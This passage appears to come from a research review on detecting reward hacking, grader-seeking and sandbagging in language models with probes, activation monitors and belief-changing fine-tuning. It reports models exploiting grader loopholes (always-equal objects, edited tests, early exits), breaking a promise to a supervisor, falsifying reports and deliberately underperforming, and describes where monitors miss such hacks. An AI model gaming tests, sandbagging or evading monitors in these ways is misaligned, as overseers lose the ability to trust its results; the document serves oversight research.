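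The score also rose about 45 steps before the model began to give more misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to code. Across checkpoints, it accounted for 77% of the variation in those answers. Both quantities rise during training, so a shared trend could produce much of that figure, though the score did rise first.

Size made a large difference. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with a PRIME score of 0.10 and hacked in 8% of attempts. Greater ability did not always mean more hacking. Among the 7- to 8-billion-parameter models compared, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the highest score, 0.82, but it hacked in 48% of attempts, less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

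### Changing the grader during training

At step 180, when the hack rate was about 40%, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training each copy with a different grader. They didn't tell the model about the change. If the model had only memorized a few tricks, closing the loopholes should have ended the hacking.

In each of three copies, they closed two of the loopholes and left a different one open. Within 60 steps, the hack rate reached 61% with the always-equal object left open, 54% with the configuration file and 49% with the early exit. At least 85% of the hacks in each copy used the open loophole. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

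Rewarding another copy based on the complete test suite nearly stopped its hacking but didn't remove what it had learned about how to hack. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed suite after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

The score can reveal to an overseer a dormant ability in a model that behaves well, but it can't show whether the model is using that ability now. The copy that hacked 3% of the time scored almost the same as the one that hacked 40% of the time. A human code reviewer who understands test suites would also score highly.

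Training on random rewards lowered the score from 0.74 to about 0.15. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the ability persists only under a coherent reward. Random rewards might also have made the model's replies vaguer in general, which would lower the score without a loss of knowledge about graders.

### Removing the directions

Ablation gives the best evidence that the model uses what the probes detect. When the researchers removed all three directions while the model wrote programs, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. Removing random directions or directions built from shuffled labels had smaller effects. In a setting without an evaluator, removing the three directions barely changed coding accuracy, from 0.61 to 0.59, while removing a direction for coding success lowered it to 0.44. The three directions came from hidden states recorded while the model judged finished solutions,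 so the model seems to use some of the same representations when it writes its own.

However, the model didn't become honest. Many of the former hacks became ordinary failures, and fewer programs passed the incomplete suite while partly solving the task. Beigi and colleagues read the result as evidence that the directions matter for behaviour that depends on the evaluator, and don't offer it as a remedy.

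Similar evidence comes from a much larger model, Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that linear probes in the model could distinguish training environments that were easier to hack from harder ones. This distinction grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

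### Reward-seekers that behave well

A gap between the model's readings for "solved" and "accepted" appears only when the model expects reward for work it represents as wrong. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a reward-seeker that would show no gap. It notices that it could write the expected test results directly into its program, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the problem properly, so both readings would be high, for example 0.9.

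To detect a well-behaved reward-seeker, an overseer has to find out what it would do if it believed the grader would reward something else. The overseer can state the grader's preference in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues found that models may treat such a statement as a test. One model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward it for doing so, which made its reward-seeking look like loyalty to users.

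They therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides, that treat the belief as an established fact. The documents describe what a grader or another party prefers, but never how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to copy. Most of the preferences concern harmless matters of style, such as whether Python code should build a list in a single expression (a list comprehension) or step by step in a loop.

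Changing only the model's belief about the grader gave ambiguous results. A model that learns that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. One test model learned that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that OpenAI's leadership must want to comply, and adopted them to please the leadership. OpenAI's account of the method explains that the documents might also just bring comprehensions to the model's attention.

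The solution was to train two copies on opposite conflicts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other's, the preferences are the other way round. Each copy reads equal amounts about both parties. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − logit R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions),

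where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds keep changes comparable when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the version trained to please users had learned its role least well.

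### What the contrast found in o3

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three matters of style, six pairs of parties and both directions of each conflict. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

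In a higher-stakes test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise after learning opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
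| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before this fine-tuning as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so it had apparently been acting as though that were already true. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, so its honesty in that condition seems to have depended on expected reward. The gap between the two conditions was also wider in the late checkpoint on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

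Models that had learned to reward hack showed a similar pattern. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks until they edited the test files instead of solving the problems. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training seems to have taught these models to follow the grader's preferences more generally.

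These results concern behaviour and come mostly from short programming tasks and from one run of one family of models. A shift towards the grader shows that the model represents the grader's preferences and acts on them, but a simple rule such as "write what graders like" would produce the same shift, so the shift doesn't show that the model computes a probability of acceptance.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

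Olmo 3 is well suited to a replication because it is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project from a course on AI safety research, reports that the effect did not reproduce in Olmo 3.

The answer in the post's title is "No", but a null result like this can have more than one explanation. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that with a new model, it would be unclear whether a null result meant that the model wasn't reward-seeking or that the setup was poor. Even in their own experiments, models that could recall the new facts when asked didn't always use them in a coding task.

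The documents also have to describe a grader that the model recognizes as its own. An OpenAI grader fits o3 better than it fits a model from another developer. This might explain the weaker effect in Kimi, although Redwood Research also had the impression that Kimi had taken up reward-seeking less than gpt-oss-120b had. Adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original weights unchanged, are a less likely explanation. vigji published adapters for Olmo, and Højmark and colleagues used adapters successfully on gpt-oss-120b.

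The important difference may be in how the models were trained. The o3 checkpoints came from a run that aimed only at capabilities, while Olmo had preference training with DPO before its reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning, because satisfying the grader is rewarded in almost any environment. A shorter or narrower run might not produce as much of it.

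Reinforcement learning does affect how often Olmo mentions being evaluated. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracked these mentions on five safety benchmarks. They were rare in pretraining, at about 1%, rose when the model learned to imitate examples, fell sharply with preference training and rose again with reinforcement learning. If the same is true of the checkpoints in the replication, Olmo became more alert to evaluation without becoming more inclined to side with the grader. Recognizing an evaluator is a separate trait from working for its approval, so a probe for recognition can't measure approval-seeking.

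### A higher reading on evaluation prompts

Researchers can also study this issue inside a model using the value axis, the direction that tracks whether Qwen's reply seems to be going well. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the axis in a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model and compared two versions of the model. Other researchers had fine-tuned one version on invented documents about Wood Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, and then trained it to add type hints to its code only when it believed it was being evaluated.

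Jiang and colleagues gave both versions ordinary coding questions. Half came with a system prompt (background instructions to the model) that mentioned Wood Labs, and half with one for normal deployment. They took the axis reading just before the reply. In the original model, readings were almost the same for both kinds of prompt. In the fine-tuned model, they were higher for the Wood Labs prompts, with a Cohen's d (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation) of about 0.7 at layer 26. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, a random Wood Labs prompt has a higher reading than a random deployment prompt about 69% of the time.

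The researchers offer two explanations. The model may associate evaluation with expected reward, in which case the axis partly follows the grader. Or evaluation may give the model a clearer idea of what counts as success, because the model has learned that the code should contain type hints. The second explanation fits the high readings in Qwen for requests for a precise format.

Familiarity is a third possible explanation, as it was when fine-tuning on mathematics or science solutions raised the reading. The fine-tuned model had been trained on many documents about Wood Labs, and the original had not. A control could fine-tune the original model on documents about a company unrelated to evaluation. If that company's name raised the reading as much as Wood Labs did, the effect would have little to do with evaluation.

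### Changing only the belief about the grader

Contrastive beliefs could separate these explanations. Two copies of a model would be trained to hold opposite beliefs about the grader, while the task and the answer stay the same. Højmark and colleagues have published their documents, so others can train such copies of open models. A researcher could then show both copies the same two correct programs, one with a comprehension and one with a loop, and read each copy's internal estimate for each program. The table gives invented readings for an estimate that follows the grader.

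| Program | Copy A: grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Copy B: grader wants loops, users want comprehensions |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Loop | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Comparing one program across the two copies would be unsafe, because fine-tuning may have raised or lowered all the readings in one of them. The researcher should instead subtract the loop's reading from the comprehension's within each copy, and then compare the results:

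(0.8 − 0.6) − (0.5 − 0.7) = 0.4.

An estimate of correctness would give zero, because both programs are correct in both copies. An estimate of the users' approval would give a negative number. Familiarity shouldn't matter much, because both copies have read equal amounts about the same two parties and the same two styles.

The answer would be most informative alongside the copies' behaviour. If the estimate and the behaviour both shifted towards the grader, the researcher would next ablate the estimate to see whether the behaviour shifted back. If only the estimate shifted, the model would represent what the grader rewards without acting on it, as Beigi and colleagues' model largely did while it trained on the complete test suite. If only the behaviour shifted, the model would be a reward-seeker whose motive this probe can't detect.

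Neither line of work alone has shown whether the estimate follows the task or the grader. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs but measured behaviour rather than an internal estimate. Jiang and colleagues did measure an internal estimate, but training had changed their model's habits at the same time as its beliefs about who was evaluating it. Beigi and colleagues changed the actual grader, so their model could adapt through the rewards it received without any prior belief about the grader.

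Fine-tuning on millions of words can shift a direction found in the original model, so the researcher would also have to confirm that the probe's direction still predicts success in each copy on tasks where style doesn't matter. Without this check, a result of zero would be as hard to interpret as the one from Olmo.

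## Do probes catch reward hacking that reading the output would miss?

An overseer can look for reward hacking without waiting for a reliable value estimate. Most activation monitors, which read a model's hidden states as it works, are classifiers trained on examples of hacked and honest attempts. They estimate the chance that an attempt is a hack, rather than the chance that it will succeed. To be worth using, a value-based signal would have to outperform these classifiers, which in turn have to outperform simply reading the answer.

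### Models fine-tuned to hack

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit how they will be scored. Their monitor passes hidden states through sparse autoencoders and estimates, at each token, which copy is generating the text. It averages these estimates over the tokens and the last four layers, and an average of at least 0.5 counts as a hack.

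The researchers tested the monitor on more copies trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. GPT-4o read the finished answers and labeled each one as a hack or not. The table shows the monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of hacks it caught. A score of 1 means that every alarm was correct and every hack was caught.

| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
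|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The monitor clearly generalized to mixtures it had never seen. But it learned to recognize which copy was writing, so it may partly detect that copy's style. The scores also can't show whether it finds anything a reader would miss, because the right answers came from a reader, GPT-4o. Any hack that the monitor caught and GPT-4o missed would have counted as a false alarm.

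A monitor that works during generation could at least flag reward hacking sooner, but the timing of the signal depended on the model. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's readings started high and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end.

### Shortcuts in code

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled individual attempts instead of copies of a model. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a programming-contest problem, with test results after each turn. It could edit the tests in one version of the task, but only its solution in the other. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a program that prints the expected output. Unlike the monitors, GPT-5.4 also saw the attempt's results on hidden tests.

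About a fifth of the 173,561 attempts contained shortcuts, largely because the prompts encouraged them. With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, the share was 0.9%. With editable tests, the share was still 19.5% after the phrase "by any means necessary" was removed from the prompt, but that prompt still made passing the tests the only goal.

The main monitor scores every token using the hidden states at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. The table compares its AUROC with that of alternative monitors. Each AUROC compares only attempts at the same problem, so a monitor can't improve its result by recognizing which problems are more likely to lead to cheating.

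| Monitor | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states during writing | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked whether the files take a shortcut | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Hidden states and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The file features include how the tests changed and whether expected outputs appear in the program. They did about as well as the hidden states overall, and better where the model could edit the tests. The researchers acknowledge that most hard-coded solutions in this setting can be detected from the text alone.

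The hidden states were more useful than the file features when each monitor could wrongly flag only 0.1% of honest attempts, catching 79% of the shortcuts compared with 44%. They could also be read before the files were complete, with an AUROC of 0.917 halfway through the final turn. The researchers compared this early reading with another probe, not with a reader of the unfinished code, and didn't measure whether it came before the shortcut itself.

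*HackTrace* includes a control relevant to value estimates, a probe trained on the same kind of hidden states to predict whether an attempt would pass the visible tests, which is what the grader rewards. When the tests were editable, this probe predicted passes with an AUROC of 0.98. Its AUROC for detecting shortcuts was 0.35, meaning it usually ranked shortcuts below honest attempts, while a probe trained on shortcuts reached 0.98. Only about 13% of the shortcuts on these problems passed the tests, so an accurate probe gave most of them a low chance of passing. An estimate of whether an attempt will pass therefore can't replace a hack classifier. The researchers didn't test the gap between estimates of passing and estimates of correctness.

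Hack classifiers are limited by the examples they learn from. When the training data contained no test tampering, the monitors detected it with an AUROC of only 0.76 to 0.82. In a different coding environment, one version of the monitor scored 0.92, but the version that did best in the original environment scored 0.63.

### A monitor prepared in advance

Examples of hacking may also come too late, because someone has to notice the hacking before collecting them. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared a monitor on GPT-OSS-20B, which had hacked in 5 of 1,995 attempts at their coding problems. They applied the monitor unchanged to a version of the model that had learned to hack in about half of its attempts through further reinforcement learning.

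The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write about 1,000 examples of reasoning and code. Half used an exploit, a quarter considered one and rejected it, and a quarter never mentioned one. The researchers then recorded the original GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states as it read these texts, so the model didn't have to hack anything itself.

The monitor uses what the researchers call representational effective theory, which summarizes hidden states much as a physicist describes a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every molecule. A small network condenses the hidden states so far into 128 numbers, called a macrostate. It learns to make each macrostate predictable from the previous one, and to make the first of the 128 numbers high when the text adopts or carries out an exploit.

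On 553 responses from the later model, the monitor separated hacking tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995. When set to flag any response with at least 20 high-scoring tokens, it flagged all 278 hacked responses and 14 of the 275 honest ones. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about exploits. In one, the model had decided to return an object that always compares as equal but never wrote the code.

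The monitor still worked after one fairly small update to the model. The test wasn't entirely blind, because the researchers had read some of the later model's responses before they designed the prompt for the synthetic examples. They also describe their alarm threshold as exploratory.

Here, too, the monitor could not outperform a check of the output, because the researchers labelled a response as hacked exactly when a text search found one of three known exploits in the final answer. The written reasoning often revealed the hack just as clearly. The prompt described the three exploits and forbade them, and the model referred to them by name, as in "Instead use hack: Always equal hack".

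Reading hidden states did let the researchers intervene while the model was generating a response, which a later check can't do. They steered the model towards a lower reading whenever the monitor's score rose above 0.5. On 64 problems, hacking fell from 37.5% to zero, and all twelve honest solutions that had passed the tests still passed. However, more responses ended without an answer.

### A probe that added almost nothing

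In a much smaller experiment, a researcher compared a probe with the simplest possible check of the output. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to work out sums from left to right, and the grader contained a planted bug that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it accepted both the correct answer, −5, and 55.

The loophole had no effect at first because the model never gave the wrong answer that the grader accepted, so training never rewarded it. The researcher then put that answer in the prompt as the result of "a previous attempt", added an example that copied such a hint, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the hack rate rose from 0 to 100%, and true accuracy fell from 64% to 0.

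A linear probe on the hidden states, averaged over the answer, detected the hacks with an AUROC of 0.998. With shuffled labels it scored 0.54, so its high score reflected real information in the hidden states. But a program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, because adding every number produces a larger total. The probability the model assigned to its own output gave 0.91.

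The probe gave no useful early warning either. It scored 0.996 on the first few tokens, but a hacked answer was only a few tokens long and those tokens already contained the copied number. At the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything, the probe scored 0.565, close to chance.

The researcher then tried to produce a hack that would be harder to see by changing the grader to give no reward unless the answer contained at least four equals signs. A cheating model would have to invent plausible working before copying the hint. The model did not learn to do this. Its hack rate reached 6% once and fell back to zero, while its true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. It could already reason honestly, which earned the same reward, and it never produced enough fake working for training to reinforce.

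These were single runs of one tiny model on one task, so they don't show that disguised hacks are rare in general. A larger model might try strategies that this one never did.

### Obvious hacks and hacks that look like honest work

The negative result should also hold when a hack leaves a recognizable sign in the output and the overseer knows what to look for, or can easily work out the right answer. The always-equal object and a deleted test are both signs of this kind.

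But a developer who has a complete check of this kind can build it into the grader, so the hack stops earning reward. The hacks that persist in training will tend to be those that no existing check covers. A probe could help catch these if it detects something they share with known hacks, but *HackTrace*'s trouble with unfamiliar test tampering suggests that it may not.

A monitor can also read the model's reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reported that a second model could catch reward hacking far better by reading a reasoning model's written thoughts than by reading its actions and outputs alone. This works only if the model mentions the hack in its reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on flawed rewards for three tasks. By the end of training, the models hacked in 87% of attempts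 on average, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks.

A hack that is absent from the reasoning may still be obvious in the output. In one task, the flawed reward favoured responses that broke a word limit. The models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that many words, which a word count would catch.

Another task was harder to check. The models scored pairs of responses that people had liked equally, and the reward favoured Gemini's responses over Claude's. A single lopsided score looks like an ordinary difference of opinion, so the bias shows only across many comparisons. A probe might help here, but Yan and Hewitt didn't test one.

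In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) chose hacks simple enough for a model to carry out without written reasoning. In one setting, they rewarded Qwen3-30B-A3B for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. The trained model's reasoning rarely explained why it corrected some users and agreed with others.

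The model treated the two groups differently, so its hidden states must have carried information about which kind of user it was answering. Finding that information wouldn't prove that the model was reward hacking, because an honest model might also notice how trusting a user is. A gap between the approval a model expects and the truth of its answer would be better evidence, so a value-based signal is most useful in cases like this.

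### When hacks are rare

In these experiments, hacks often made up between a fifth and a half of the test attempts. They may be far rarer in ordinary use, in which case most alarms could be false even if the detector is good.

Suppose that 1 attempt in 1,000 is a hack, and that a detector catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts. Among 100,000 attempts there are 100 hacks, of which it catches 80. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest attempts. The share of alarms that are right is

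80 / (80 + 999) ≈ 0.074, or about 7%.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common hacks are, so it doesn't show how many of a monitor's alarms would be false when hacks are rare. The hidden-state monitor in *HackTrace* caught 92% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts. About 96% of its alarms would be right if a fifth of attempts used shortcuts, as in its test data, but only about 8% would be right if 1 in 1,000 did. A stricter threshold that caught 79% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest attempts would raise the 8% to 44%.

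Even these figures hold only if the false-alarm rate stays the same in use. When the researchers removed "by any means necessary" from the prompt for editable tests, the threshold chosen to give 1% false alarms flagged 3% of honest attempts.

A detector whose alarms are usually false can still save a lot of work if each alarm only leads to a closer look. In the example, a second check would have to examine 1,079 attempts instead of 100,000. If it confirmed 90% of the real hacks and wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, 72 hacks and about 10 honest attempts would remain, so 88% of the remaining alarms would be right. This assumes that the second check is no more likely to wrongly flag these honest attempts than any others. The second check would not catch the 20 hacks that the detector missed.

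OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system of this kind. Activation classifiers run at every token and pass their alarms to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. The system looks for dangers such as data theft and unauthorized access rather than wrong programs that pass weak tests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies the same principle to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards. Its first stage can flag more exchanges because it sends them for review instead of refusing them.

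### A fair comparison

To find out whether a value estimate adds anything, researchers would have to run four detectors on the same attempts:

| Detector | What it reads | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Value reading | Hidden states, for the gap between expected acceptance and correctness | Attempts with verdicts from the grader and a stricter check |
| Hack classifier | Hidden states | Labelled examples of hacking |
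| Reasoning reader | The model's written reasoning | A description of the intended task |
| Output check | The finished answer | Known signs of hacking or a way to verify the answer |

The labels should come from a source that none of the detectors has access to, such as hidden tests or the true reward in Yan and Hewitt's tasks. Otherwise the detector most similar to the labeling method will score best because of how the test was set up. The attempts should include hacks that are hard to spot in the output, some of them of a type missing from the training data, and honest attempts at the same problems. The *HackTrace* data would be a convenient starting point because its attempts were run against both visible and hidden tests, but most of its shortcuts are too easy to see in the code.

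Each detector should also have the same false-alarm rate, and that rate should be low because hacks are rare in real use. The researchers could then count the hacks that the value reading catches and the other three detectors miss.

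## Could a mismatch between expected and actual success reveal sandbagging?

Unlike reward hacking, which inflates a model's score, sandbagging keeps the score below what the model could achieve. An overseer could try to catch it by predicting how well a model should do on an evaluation and checking whether it falls short. The prediction could come from a correctness probe that reads the model's hidden states before it starts to answer.

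### Adding up the predictions

Suppose the evaluation has n questions and the probe gives question i a chance pᵢ of a correct answer. If the probe is calibrated and the model does its best, the expected number of correct answers is

E = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The actual number will vary around E. If success on one question doesn't depend on success on another, the standard deviation is

SD = √[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)].

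If a model gives itself a 0.8 chance of success on each of 200 questions, E is 160 and the SD is √32, or about 5.7. An honest model should score between about 149 and 171 in 95% of evaluations. A score of 90 is 70 below E, or more than 12 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

But the probe might be wrong. Suppose it estimates 0.8 when the model's true chance is 0.7. An honest model gets about 140 of 200 questions right, which is 20 short of the prediction, or 3.5 standard deviations. A calibrated probe would produce such a shortfall less than once in 1,000 evaluations, so the overseer would wrongly suspect the model. A longer evaluation makes this worse. With 2,000 questions, the same error leaves the model 200 answers short, and the standard deviation is only about 18, so the shortfall is 11 standard deviations.

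An overseer can allow for this error. If the probe overstates the chance of success by at most 10 percentage points, an honest model should average at least 140, and three standard deviations below that is about 120. A score of 90 would still stand out, but a model that deliberately lowered its score from 160 to 130 would go undetected. Real sandbagging may be that small. In the auditing game described below, one sandbagging model scored only 13 percentage points higher on a hacking test when the evaluators' opponents unlocked its full ability.

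An error of 10 points is also optimistic for a probe on unfamiliar tasks. Zhang and colleagues' probes, trained on easier mathematics, had a calibration error of at least 0.25 on AIME problems. If all of that were overconfidence, an honest model would get at least 50 fewer answers right than predicted on 200 questions.

The overseer could recalibrate the probe on the evaluation's own questions, but only using attempts in which the model was trying. If the model was already sandbagging in those attempts, the probe learns to predict failure, and the gap between expected and actual success disappears. Attempts at ordinary tasks are less likely to involve sandbagging but may differ too much from the evaluation. Taylor and colleagues describe the same trade-off for their own probes.

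No published study appears to have run this test by summing a probe's predictions over an evaluation and comparing the total with the score, so the evidence for it is indirect. Taylor and colleagues list self-evaluation and methods based on uncertainty or calibration among the approaches they didn't investigate.

### Chance as the expected score

One version of the test needs no probe, because a score well below chance suggests that a model is avoiding answers it knows. On 200 questions with four options each, guessing yields 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a score of 30 would be more than three standard deviations below average. According to *Below-Chance Blindness*, forensic neuropsychologists have long used this reasoning to detect people who fake an impairment.

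This test catches only a model that scores below chance. A model that could get 160 right but deliberately gets 90 is still well above the 50 expected from guessing. The small models mentioned earlier didn't fall below chance either, but they favoured certain answer positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B put 58% of its answers on options E and F. That pattern is suspicious, but a model could avoid it by spreading out its wrong answers.

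*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses a sequence of an agent's scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. Like the below-chance test, it needs no access to the model's weights. But if a model consistently performs like a weaker one, scores alone give little evidence of whether it is sandbagging, so a probe would be most useful in that case.

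### What counts as success for a model that wants to fail

A model's estimate of its success depends on what it is trying to do. A goalkeeper who has taken a bribe to lose succeeds by letting the other team score. Similarly, if a language model is trying to fail an evaluation, its internal estimate of its success might stay high while it writes a wrong answer.

The earlier results make this plausible. The value axis, which tracks whether the model's reply seems to be going well, came from a game with arbitrary criteria, and the directions in the emoji maze changed with the points. These directions seem to follow whatever currently counts as success. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the value axis to measure a model's goals without relying on its own reports of them. They acknowledge that a model's "belief about the current value" has no precise definition, so researchers could reasonably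 construct the axis in other ways. Two such axes might agree on ordinary tasks but disagree about a model that is sandbagging.

An overseer could compare this kind of progress direction with a probe for whether the answer just written is correct. The table shows what the two readings might mean when the answer is wrong.

| Correctness probe | Progress direction | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
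| Low | High | The model is failing on purpose |
| Low | Low | The model is trying and recognizes that it has failed |
| High | High | The model has made an honest mistake |
| High | Low | The model wants to fail but believes it has given the right answer |

A low correctness reading with a high progress reading would be the best evidence of sandbagging. It isn't conclusive, because a reward hack can produce the same pattern when the model expects a weak grader to accept a wrong answer. The score helps to separate the two, since a hack raises it while sandbagging lowers it. The pattern can also be innocent, as when a teacher asks a model to write the wrong options for a quiz and the model succeeds by writing something false.

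If both readings are low, the overseer still can't rule out sandbagging. The progress direction may follow correctness or the general quality of the text instead of the model's goal, in which case deliberate failure looks the same as honest failure.

The expected-versus-actual test works only if the reading estimates what the model could achieve if it tried. An accurate value estimate already accounts for deliberate failures, so actual success won't fall short of it. A progress direction can't be used to predict a score because it has no scale.

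Researchers could test this with a model that underperforms unless its prompt contains a password. They would give it the same questions with and without the password and record the progress and correctness readings each time. If the progress reading stayed high without the password while the correctness reading fell, the progress direction would seem to follow the model's goal. But the model would need to have such a goal, and Taylor and colleagues warn that training can instil underperformance as a reflex, without any conception of failing on purpose.

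### Models that give one answer and represent another

The comparison depends on a model retaining the right answer, or some estimate of its ability, while it gives a wrong answer. Good evidence for this comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned 96 models, each to answer one kind of question in two ways. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a sum counts as correct under Bob's rule only if its first digit is one too high.

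The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output, rather than the truth, would reproduce Bob's mistakes. In the middle layers, the probes' predictions mostly matched the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful cases.

In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. An overseer may have to do the same, since a model's truthfulness is easiest to verify on easy questions. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained and tested on Alice's correct answers and 0.53 for one that had learned Bob's. It recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two scores.

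The choice of layer was important because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. An overseer who used those probes might find no mismatch even though the middle layers contained the right answer.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's behaviour without any examples of it. They recorded the usual pattern of probe readings on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but the detector could have succeeded by responding to the name Bob. When EleutherAI used many different names in a follow-up, the original method did worse. The best alternative averaged 0.87 when scoring each case alone and 0.94 when using the whole test set. No method worked consistently on two of the datasets.

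Bob follows a bad rule but has no reason to hide anything. So although these models show that the right answer can survive inside a model, it might not survive in one that is sandbagging. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, came closer to testing sandbagging by using models made to conceal what they know.

The method borrows from the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to it. Here the items are the options of a multiple-choice question. Dingeto took the hidden state at the end of each option and found the direction that separates right options from wrong ones on questions the model answered correctly when honest. The position of each option along this direction is its recognition score r. The measure of concealment is

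D = highest r − r of the option the model chose.

Suppose options A to D have scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The model seems to recognize B as correct. The gap between the highest score and the score of the model's answer is 0 if it answers B and 0.6 if it answers C.

Dingeto tested whether D could separate wrong answers to questions the model knew from answers to questions it didn't know. The table compares D's AUROC with that of a detector that used only the model's outputs, for three versions of Gemma 2 9B. Circuit-breaking is training that makes a hidden ability harder to unlock.

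| Model | Recognition scores | Outputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer correctly only after a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The outputs did well on the last two models because those models gave their wrong answers with low confidence. Recognition scores helped most when a model concealed its knowledge confidently.

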